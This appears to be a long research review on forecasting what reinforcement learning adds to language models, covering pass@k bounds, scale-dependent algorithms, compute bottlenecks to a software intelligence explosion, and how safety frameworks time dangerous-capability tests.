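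A forecast based on pass@128 would have been badly wrong here. A forecast based on a short RL trial could have been wrong too, because the model still had almost no success 400 steps after the switch to the strict reward.

But RL could have produced this result by amplifying existing abilities. At first the partial reward reinforced programs that passed a few tests, which the model could already write. Each stage of training may have amplified something the model did occasionally, even though the starting model solved whole puzzles too rarely to measure. A forecaster might therefore have learned more from the share of tests passed than from the share of puzzles solved.

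Partial credit doesn't always get RL started. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tried denser rewards, incentives for varied answers and better ways of assigning credit to individual steps on a task in which a model must find a path through a graph. None of these worked when the base model never produced a correct answer. The two studies used different tasks and rewards, and it isn't clear in advance which kinds of partial credit lead to a full solution.

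*MATH-Beyond* (2025) can be used to look for similar jumps in ordinary mathematics. It tested a range of open models with up to 8 billion parameters and collected 181 problems that at least one model failed to solve in 1,024 attempts, including 41 that every model failed. If ordinary RL enabled these models to solve many of the problems they had failed, a bound based on 1,024 attempts would be too low.

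### Combining skills

RL might also add an ability by combining old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue that a model that can work out f(x) and g(x) separately can learn through RL to work out f(g(x)). If so, it would be harder to forecast a model's abilities from tests of individual skills, because a model could have every skill a solution needs and still fail until RL trained it to combine them.

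Later experiments suggest that this depends on what the model has already practised. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes experiments on chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. When the SFT data included chains of two problems, RL brought large gains on chains of three to five. When the SFT data had only single problems, the model could solve each part, but RL did not improve its scores on the chains. The paper notes that this is in tension with the findings of Yuan's team.

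*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure in mathematics. After RL on separate skills, models often scored above 69% on each skill, but in almost all cases they could not solve problems that combined two of them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds stronger transfer in the other direction, where training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

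Sampling the model on the combined task would therefore be a safer basis for a forecast than its scores on the parts. If the model occasionally completes a short chain, RL may enable it to complete longer ones.

### RL early in pretraining

Another way to test whether sampling predicts the outcome of RL is to train checkpoints from different stages of pretraining. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* used checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of them high-quality mathematics. The researchers trained each checkpoint with RL alone, SFT alone, or SFT followed by RL.

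After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, reinforcement learning (RL) raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. Marin's general models need about 40 times as much compute to beat chance on benchmarks. By 10 billion tokens, RL alone did as well as supervised fine-tuning followed by RL.

Versions of the base model with higher pass@k before RL generally had higher pass@k afterwards, on both GSM8K and MATH. The researchers suggest that developers could use base-model pass@k as a quick check of whether RL is worth trying.

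The check has two weaknesses. First, sampling the base model cannot predict differences between RL runs that start from that same model. With base models trained on 4 to 10 billion tokens, RL succeeded with some random seeds and failed with others. In one pair of runs from the same 4-billion-token version, the training rewards were almost identical, but one model made large gains on GSM8K and the other barely improved. Second, the 18% comes from a run that succeeded.

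The second weakness concerns the size of the gain from RL. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same text scored higher on MATH than the smaller model, both before and after RL, but its gain from RL was no larger. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining made its gain much larger. Base-model scores therefore predict a model's score after RL better than they predict how much RL will add. Duan found the same for individual problems.

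Applying RL directly to the base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When SFT came first, RL raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. The researchers infer that the narrowing Yue's team observed comes from earlier SFT, not from RL itself.

That explanation doesn't fit Yue's mathematics results, because those models had no SFT before RL either. The two studies also tested different ranges of k. Yue's base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to overtake the RL-trained ones, while this experiment stopped at 32. The base models in this experiment were also much weaker and had trouble following the question format, so RL may have raised pass@32 partly by teaching them how to present an answer.

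### Easy and hard chess puzzles

In the chess experiments behind their joint law for pretraining and RL, Shen and colleagues found that RL consistently raised pass@1 but left pass@16 nearly flat for all but the smallest model. To find out why, they estimated how likely a 50-million-parameter model was to play each legal move before and after RL, averaging over 128 chains of thought per position.

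They first tested whether RL simply sharpens the model's existing preferences:

p_RL(a) ∝ p_SFT(a)^α

Here p_SFT(a) is the probability of move a after SFT, p_RL(a) is its probability after RL, and α is the same for every position. If α is 2, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 78%, 20% and 2%. The most likely move becomes more likely, and the order of the moves stays the same. After 750 steps of RL, the best-fitting value of α was 1.35, but the formula accounted for only 17% of the change in the probabilities, so RL was evidently making changes more specific to each position.

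RL's effect depended on the puzzle's difficulty. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard ones, it more often brought a correct move with a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move. During RL, the correct move rose from near the bottom to become the most probable, while a different wrong move also held a large share.

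This is good evidence against uniform sharpening, but much weaker evidence against a bound based on sampling. A move with a probability of 4% has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 50 attempts, so a researcher could have found many of these "discovered" moves without RL. The comparison also starts from the model after SFT, which may already have added abilities that the pretrained model lacked.

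RL strengthened wrong moves, which helps explain why pass@16 hardly improved. It made some puzzles easier to solve and others harder, and the two effects largely cancelled out over 16 attempts. In the larger chess models, more pretraining often raised pass@16 further than using the same compute for RL.

### Coverage after 1,024 attempts

Cheng and colleagues, who also tested the curve fits for short runs, measured pass@k for k up to 1,024 on a wider set of tasks. The table gives their results for Qwen3-14B-Base before and after 200 steps of RL on mathematics problems. BoxNet is a planning task in which the model writes instructions for moving coloured boxes to their targets.

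| Benchmark | Base, pass@1 | Base, pass@4 | After RL, pass@1 | Base, pass@1024 | After RL, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 86.2% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 32.3% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 22.8% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| CodeContests | 19.7% | 32.3% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7% | 69.1% | 46.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% |
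| BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

Pass@1 rose on every benchmark, but pass@1024 fell on some and rose on others. The fall on MATH500 and AIME 2024 matches Yue's results. On BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeded, the share of problems solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%, and to 67% when the training also included programming problems.

The AIME changes are less informative than they look, because two of the 30 questions account for the whole change in each contest. On the 2024 contest, the base model answered one of those questions correctly in three of its 1,024 attempts and the other in one, and the RL-trained model never answered either correctly. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce at least one correct answer to a given question in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice, so the 100% result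 there is weak evidence about reasoning.

BoxNet provides stronger evidence. Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT failed all 1,024 attempts at one of the problems before RL on mathematics, and succeeded in 749 of 1,024 (73%) afterward. The true success rate before training could still have been as high as about 0.3%, so the model may already have been able to solve the problem. But someone forecasting from the attempts before training would have predicted failure.

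RL can also make a model fail a problem it often solved before. Qwen3-14B-Base solved one programming problem on 375 of 1,024 attempts, at least once with an efficient method based on sorting. After RL on mathematics and programming, every program it wrote for this problem was too slow to pass.

Cheng's team also compared how the models solved problems. They collected 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions and used another language model to group the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. But 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 answers after RL used binary search, a faster method.

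Sixteen answers are too few to show that a strategy is new. A strategy that the base model uses in 5% of its answers has a 44% chance of not appearing in a sample of 16. Cheng and colleagues prove that coverage can grow or shrink even if RL only shifts probability among strategies the model already has. Which happens depends mainly on problems with a success rate near 1/k, where k is the number of attempts. If RL raises the success rate on a problem from 0.01% to 1%, the chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to almost 100%. A large increase in pass@1024 is therefore compatible with amplification, although it still shows that the base model's pass@1024 was not an upper bound on performance after RL.

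### What sampling the base model can forecast

Sampling seems most reliable for deciding which of several similar base models will do best after RL. A researcher could also estimate pass@k for a base model that nobody has trained yet, by using a pretraining scaling law to predict its loss and then estimating pass@k from that loss. In chess, pretraining loss explained 89% of the variation in pass@16 before RL, but only 77% of the variation in pass@1. Shen's team has shown this relationship only for chess models after SFT, so a forecaster would have to fit it again for language models.

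Sampling is less helpful for predicting the score after a particular amount of RL. After 200 steps of RL on mathematics, Qwen3-14B's pass@1 was within about 1.3 percentage points of the base model's pass@4 on four of the six benchmarks. But Gemma gained much less from the same training. On AIME 2024 its pass@1 rose from 24.4% to only 27.8%, although its pass@4 before training was 39.3%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model started at almost the same AIME score as Qwen3-14B and reached 77.9% after far more RL. A forecaster therefore needs at least a short RL run on the model in question to measure how quickly its occasional successes become reliable.

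Base-model pass@k is a reasonable upper limit for ordinary RL on mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward, where trained models have usually stayed well below it. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* also argues that such training leaves a model's upper limit unchanged. Rewards for hard problems may be even rarer in practice than pass@1024 suggests. Cheng's run made only about 34 attempts at each training problem, so the model had roughly a 3% chance of earning any reward on a problem with a 0.1% success rate, unless practice on other problems raised that rate first.

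A model can also get past the limit by practising on other problems. Gemma learned to solve its BoxNet problem by training on mathematics. Partial credit, hints and distillation can also help a model solve problems on which it has never succeeded. If a base model never solves a problem when sampled, that result therefore helps forecast only one training method, and developers can use a different one.

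## Whether results from small runs hold at large scale

In the ScaleRL experiments, some RL methods that were ahead early in training finished behind others. Developers who compare methods in small runs and give the full budget to the best one can make the same mistake, choosing a method that ends up worse than one they rejected.

A method is scale-dependent when its benefit over an alternative grows, shrinks or changes sign as compute increases. Base-dependent techniques are one example, since their benefit grows with the compute spent on the base model. Network designs, data selection and RL algorithms can be scale-dependent too.

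### Two methods whose curves cross

Suppose a developer compares two pretraining methods by their excess loss, which is the pretraining loss minus the irreducible loss E. With 10¹⁸ FLOP, the old method has an excess loss of 1.00, and each tenfold increase in compute lowers it by 10%. The new method starts at 1.10, but each tenfold increase lowers it by 15%. The last column of the table gives the new method's compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method would need to reach the same loss, divided by the compute the new method used.

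| Compute, FLOP | Excess loss, old method | Excess loss, new method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.12 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.81 | 0.79 | 1.5 |
| 10²² | 0.66 | 0.57 | 18 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.53 | 0.41 | 220 |

The curves cross at about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A developer who tested both methods only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would reject the new method, which is eventually 220 times more efficient. A second test at 10¹⁹ FLOP would give some sign of the crossing, because the new method's disadvantage falls from 10% at 10¹⁸ to 4% at 10¹⁹.

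A technique can also help in small runs but not in large ones. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites a paper on filtering low-quality text out of pretraining data. Filtering helped when compute was low, but its benefit shrank as compute grew, and with enough compute it was best not to filter at all.

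### How much past progress depended on scale

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made language-model pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues used very small models to look for the sources of this gain.

The first experiments were ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one component at a time and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss. Most components, such as the optimiser or the way the network encodes word order, reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. Together, these improvements and the switch from the LSTM, the previous standard design, to the transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor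 of 21.7, so even at one fixed scale, small tests of individual changes can greatly overstate their combined effect.

The team then trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, and fitted a curve to each:

excess loss = A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, and α sets how quickly the loss falls. The team found α = 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about 19% of the transformer's excess loss and 14% of the LSTM's. This difference compounds as compute grows. The transformer's compute-equivalent gain was 7.9 times at a fairly high loss and 29 times at a lower one, and the team extrapolated it to about 77 times at 2017 compute levels.

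The other large scale-dependent gain came from correcting OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, which allocated too much of any extra compute to parameters and too little to data. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the fit, so even a curve fitted to small runs can give the wrong recommendation for large ones. According to Gundlach's calculation, OpenAI's recipe and the Chinchilla recipe become almost equally efficient within the range OpenAI had tested, then differ more as scale grows.

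At 2023 compute levels, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes contribute 1,309-fold, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would be only about 20-fold.

These figures come from a very long extrapolation. By the 6ND formula, the largest transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, less than 1/60,000 of the 2023 level. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would be as low as 485 times or as high as 35,860 times. The transformer would be far ahead in either case, so the small runs predict which design is better much more reliably than they predict the size of its advantage.

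The results are partly encouraging for researchers with little compute. Transformers with and without the refinements made since 2017 improved at almost the same rate, so a small run would have ranked them correctly. Detecting the transformer's steeper curve did not take much compute either, since the final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 processors. However, the team already knew which design had succeeded, and it warns that some methods may hurt performance in small runs and help only in large ones.

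The share of progress that depends on scale may be even higher than 88%, because the team assumed that mixture-of-experts models give a constant 2x gain. Forethought cites two studies that disagree widely about the size of the gain (7x at 10²² FLOP in one, 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other), but both found that it grows with compute.

Gundlach's team did not study reasoning RL or agent scaffolds. Forethought thinks RL probably depends strongly on scale, but says no one has measured this as cleanly as the effect of scale on pretraining loss. RL follows several other training stages, each of which can affect the result. Its most valuable effect may be on unfamiliar tasks, and there is no agreed way to measure that. The chess experiments measured how the gain from RL grows with pretraining, but only in one narrow subject.

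### Two RL algorithms at different budgets

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) shows how the choice of RL algorithm can depend on the budget. The paper, from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, compares Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). GRPO scores each answer against the average of its group. PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward from each point in an attempt, and uses those predictions to score individual steps.

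A critic reduces the random noise in each update, but errors in its predictions can push every update in a slightly wrong direction. Larger batches, with more attempts per update, average out the noise but not these errors. The team describes the effect with this approximation:

agreement ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

Agreement is 1 when an update points in exactly the best direction for raising the reward, and 0 when it is unrelated to that direction. B is the batch size, ν measures the noise, and c is the agreement that a very large batch would approach. In an invented example, PPO has c = 0.80 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 0.95 and ν = 1,000. With a batch of 100 attempts, PPO's agreement is 0.57 and GRPO's is 0.29. With a batch of 10,000, PPO's is 0.80 and GRPO's is 0.91. The two methods have equal agreement at a batch size of about 2,100.

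The team ran more than 1,200 experiments, but only 96 used language models. The rest trained small networks on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged robot run. The table compares GRPO with a version of PPO that relies only lightly on its critic.

| Task | Batch size from which PPO no longer leads | Result at the largest batch |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | 4 (smallest tested) | GRPO ahead |
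| Pendulum, 25 actions | 1,024 | GRPO ahead |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | 65,536 | Tie |
| Running robot, 5 actions | 16 | GRPO ahead |
| Running robot, 25 actions | 16,384 | Tie |
| Running robot, 200 actions | None tested | PPO ahead |
| Mathematics, 3B language model | 1,024 | Tie |
| Command-line tasks, 4B language model | 2,048 | Tie |

On the command-line tasks, PPO scored up to 5.9 percentage points higher than GRPO at batch sizes of 128 and 512. PPO with a batch of 128 also matched GRPO with a batch of 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048, the methods scored within 0.6 points of each other, and GRPO used 18–29% less compute. A developer who chose PPO based on the small runs would therefore spend extra compute on a critic that brings no benefit in the large ones. These results come from one training run per setting, so they are less certain than the mathematics results, which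 come from three.

The crossing point also moved by a factor of thousands as the tasks got longer, so a developer who found it with short, inexpensive tasks could badly misjudge it for long ones. The approximation might help, and it closely matched the measurements in the control tasks. But the team estimated c and ν from batches of 65,536 attempts and then predicted the results of smaller batches, whereas a forecaster has to predict the results of large batches from small ones.

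All runs within each language setting started from the same base model, so the study shows how results change with the amount of RL but not how they change with the strength of the base model.

### When experiments have to be near the frontier

If developers can trust only experiments close to the scale of their final model, research gets more expensive with each generation of models. For example, if a useful test takes a hundredth of the compute of the largest training run, a tenfold increase in that run makes each test need ten times the compute, and a fixed research budget covers a tenth as many tests.

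In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) argues that the benefits of the most important advances have usually depended on scale. His team tested several improvements on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times. The team estimated from the literature that compute-dependent advances such as the transformer gave gains of 10 to 50 times or more. However, the team trained only one size of model and relied partly on published work to decide which advances needed scale. Gundlach's experiments at several sizes are stronger evidence for the same general claim.

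*The least understood driver of AI progress*, published later by Epoch AI, similarly suggests that a few scale-dependent changes may account for much of the measured efficiency gain, and that better data may account for most software progress. If so, past efficiency gains would be weaker evidence of how quickly researchers find new algorithms.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has objected that researchers might extrapolate from smaller experiments, and pointed out that progress did not slow even as the number of training runs near the frontier fell. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company can now use hundreds of Nvidia H100 processors. That is small beside a frontier run, but probably large enough to reveal many scale-dependent effects. Experiments of that size would let large companies avoid constant frontier runs, but would not help researchers who cannot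 afford them.

The dispute matters for a software intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware. Such systems could do the work of many more researchers, but their experiments would still share a fixed amount of compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for scarce compute. In their model, algorithms improve at this rate:

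rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of current algorithms, K is research compute and L is research labour, human or AI. F combines K and L into a single measure of research effort. The constant θ sets the overall speed, φ shows how progress so far affects further progress, and λ allows for wasted effort when many researchers work at once.

The result depends mainly on σ, the elasticity of substitution of F. If σ is above 1, more labour can make up for a lack of compute. If σ is below 1, compute limits research effort however much labour is available. An explosion would then require φ to be above 1, and in that case even a constant number of human researchers would eventually produce one, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

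To estimate σ, they looked at how the mix of compute and staff changed as prices changed:

ln(K / L) = constant + σ × ln(w / r)

Here w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If compute becomes cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using much more compute per researcher, σ is high. Data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 gave σ = 2.58, so compute and labour appeared to be good substitutes.

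They then replaced research compute in the model with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

The factor x is how many times more useful experiments a company can run by extrapolating from smaller runs. If experiments at a thousandth of frontier scale are reliable, x is 1,000. A company whose research compute is a third of its training compute can then run about 333 useful experiments. If its training run grows tenfold while its research compute stays the same, it can run only about 33.

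With this change, the estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. So the two versions of the model, fitted to the same 27 observations, lead to opposite conclusions about whether compute would limit an explosion.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no data on most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

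In their model, if x stays constant, its size affects neither the estimate of σ nor the conditions for an explosion. Reliable small runs make research more productive at every date, but experiments still become more expensive as the frontier advances. If AI systems became steadily better at extrapolating from small runs, x would rise over time and the outlook would change.

Other researchers leave the question open. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats experimental compute as a possible bottleneck if it complements AI ability. The essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that new experiments are the best way to get better evidence.

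### Davidson's reply

People who expect an intelligence explosion often cite how quickly algorithms have improved. But if much of that improvement came from giving existing methods more compute, progress would slow once compute stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this argument but thinks it calls for only a small correction.

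He illustrates it with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. According to the scaling curve for the 2025 algorithms, matching the 2026 model with those algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP. The apparent efficiency gain is 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3 times.

The company then asks how well the 2026 algorithms would do with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that performance, the gain at constant compute is 2.5 times. The rest of the apparent gain came from using the new algorithms at a larger scale.

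Davidson thinks the correction is small because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months. Compute has little time to grow between comparisons, and both the old and new algorithms use older scale-dependent methods such as the transformer, so the continuing gains from those methods cancel out. The correction is much larger for a study that measures progress against the LSTM over a decade, during which training compute grew by a factor of millions.

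As a rough check on these numbers, in Gundlach's curves the transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 when compute triples, while Davidson's example implies a factor of 1.3. His correction is therefore plausible even for a year dominated by a change that depends strongly on scale, and most years probably bring nothing comparable to the transformer.

But a small correction could change the conclusion. Davidson's measure of returns to research, r, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. In his account, an explosion needs r to be above 1. Lowering the annual efficiency gain from 3.3 to 2.5 times reduces the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter, so an estimate of r = 1.2 would fall to 0.9.

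There is some reason to think the true value is close to the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, uses a different model and describes current efficiency progress as "on the knife-edge". An intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of its simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all other factors combined.

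The most useful data would show how well each year's new algorithms perform at the previous year's compute, and how the old algorithms scale. A company that builds a ladder of models for each new method could estimate both without another full-size run. Davidson asks companies to publish these figures, and Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson and his colleague James Tillman, also argues for releasing company data.

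*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a chart of Anthropic's pretraining loss over time, released after OpenAI had released its own. Successive models differ in both algorithms and compute, so these charts cannot separate their effects.

Fixed compute may also affect which methods researchers can discover, and even a perfect correction for past growth would not account for this. Forethought argues that larger experiments make scale-dependent improvements easier to notice, so researchers with fixed compute could miss some. But if an explosion began after compute had already grown enormously, there might be many undiscovered methods that work at the new scale.

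### How wide the gap can be

A developer choosing between two methods only needs to know which will do better at the target scale. For pretraining methods, the evidence supports choosing from runs a hundred or more times smaller than the target, provided that tests at several scales show the leading method's advantage holding steady or growing. If the advantage is shrinking, the developer needs to test near the scale where the other method is expected to catch up before making a final choice.

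For RL methods, a comparison at a single compute budget supports conclusions at no more than about twice that budget. A sixteenfold increase in batch size turned PPO's lead into a tie, and in ScaleRL, longer answers went from clearly behind to ahead when compute roughly doubled. Tests at several budgets should allow extrapolation further, but these studies don't establish how much further.

Predicting a score is harder than choosing a method, because the size of the difference matters as well as its direction. With a fixed pretraining method, the Delphi forecast of loss was accurate across a 300-fold gap in scale. Kaplan also says loss is a good way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that loss does not depend on the RL stage.

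Tests on language models support forecasting scores after RL at only about two to three times the compute used in the fit. Zheng's tests on video-game agents supported forecasts at 100 times the compute, but those agents had no pretrained base model. Developers have raised RL compute more than tenfold from one model to the next, which is well beyond what the language-model tests support.

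## What this means for forecasting dangerous capabilities

A developer that wants safeguards in place before its models can do serious harm has to estimate when they will become capable of it. A technique that doesn't improve today's models could bring that date forward with little warning. Reasoning RL made models much more capable in 2024, so it is a useful test case for whether anyone could have foreseen such a jump.

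### The acceleration of 2024

The research organisation Epoch AI tracks progress with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it uses item response theory, a statistical method that places models and benchmarks on the same scale. A common form of the method is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(S − D)))

*P* is the model's expected score on a benchmark, *S* is its ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* determines how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because the method can estimate *S* from any subset of benchmarks, Epoch can compare models that have no benchmarks in common.

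Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index rose by about 15 points a year in the two years after April 2024, up from about 8 points a year in the two years before. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of software tasks that models can complete, and growth in that length accelerated by 40% in October 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, so the timing only roughly fits reasoning RL.

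A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, used four measures, including a combined mathematics index. Programs can check answers for RL most easily in mathematics and software, so an acceleration in those subjects may be a poor guide to abilities that are harder to check, such as persuasion.

In November 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving faster during the acceleration in 2024, but Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled only in late 2025. Many people attributed Anthropic's later acceleration to AI systems helping with the company's research. nostalgebraist suggests it may simply have been the speed-up from large-scale reasoning RL, which reached Anthropic later than OpenAI.

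In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's progress in several ways and found that the data also fit a one-off jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. The forecast depends on which explanation is right, because a one-off gain from RL or model size need not recur, while help from AI could keep accelerating research.

An industry-wide trend can hide which companies have adopted a technique and when. A forecaster who studied only Anthropic's models in 2024 would have seen no acceleration, although the technique already worked elsewhere.

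### Who could have foreseen it

Suppose a forecaster had extended the old trend of 8 points a year from GPT-4o, released in May 2024. GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal version of the index, so the forecast for April 2025 would have been about 134. OpenAI's o3, released that month, scores 149. If the two versions of the index have similar scales, the forecast would have been too low by nearly two years of progress at the old rate.

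In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed for improving models after pretraining helped more on the relevant benchmarks than a fivefold increase in training compute would. But their estimates covered existing techniques and did not predict when a new one would start to work. The forecasts that Ruan and colleagues registered in May 2024 had the same limit, because no public model used reasoning RL yet.

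OpenAI had better evidence more than a year before it released o1-preview. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that a project called RLSlow produced results in mid-2023 that made the company confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models.

So people who could run RL on a strong base model could have foreseen the jump, at least in outline. This supports using short runs more than it supports using small base models. Zhang's GPT-2 experiment suggests that a small model could also have shown some effect, but the experiment relied on reasoning traces from a newer model. Outsiders in 2023 had neither those traces nor OpenAI's results.

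A forecast of pretraining loss would not have helped much. OpenAI has since published the losses of its base models, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that they differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining. The earliest figures are somewhat uncertain because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

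### Rules on forecasts and repeated tests

Developers' safety frameworks specify when to test models for dangerous abilities and what safeguards the results require. A developer can't run every test continuously, so a framework needs a rule for how much a model may change before the next round of tests.

Early frameworks used both compute and time to decide when to test models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment when a model's improvement on risk-relevant tests was equivalent to a fourfold increase in compute, or when six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. It also called for informal forecasts of whether further training would change the results before the next round of testing. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every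 three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised these documents.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, calls more directly for forecasts. Companies that sign it agree to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far, and to state their assumptions and uncertainties. They also agree to run lighter evaluations at chosen points during development and to allow a safety margin for abilities that improve after an assessment.

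Developers who test at intervals assume that a model just below a dangerous level will show warning signs. This is reasonable for an ability that improves gradually, but a base-dependent technique may greatly improve the next model even if it does nothing for the one being tested. The time limits and safety margins offer some protection, but a developer still has to choose a margin for a technique whose effect it has never seen.

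Compute alone is an even weaker guide. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute to define frontier models. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than this to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still more than the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Microsoft AI used for the main pretraining phase of MAI-Base-1.

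Measuring finished models avoids part of this problem. Anthropic used its version of the capabilities index to track progress when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The index uses scores from after RL, so it includes the gains that compute and pretraining loss leave out. But it can only measure a gain after someone has trained the model.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

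In November 2026, Pachocki, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), proposed that developers use perplexity to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how uncertain a base model is about the next token:

perplexity = e^L

L is the pretraining loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of about 2, so the model's average uncertainty is about the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

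Pachocki argues that most AI techniques use intelligence that comes from pretraining, so progress in predicting text is the key measure to track. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures the loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematics problems at about 0.76. The essay puts the next range of new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Under the proposal, developers would not pass an agreed limit until they could monitor their models' behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone.

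Loss is worth considering as a measure because it keeps falling after models reach the top score on a benchmark, and a developer can measure it before RL, the stage that may make a model dangerous. It could also give some warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. But a developer would have to know which abilities correspond to which level of loss, and that relationship has not been stable.

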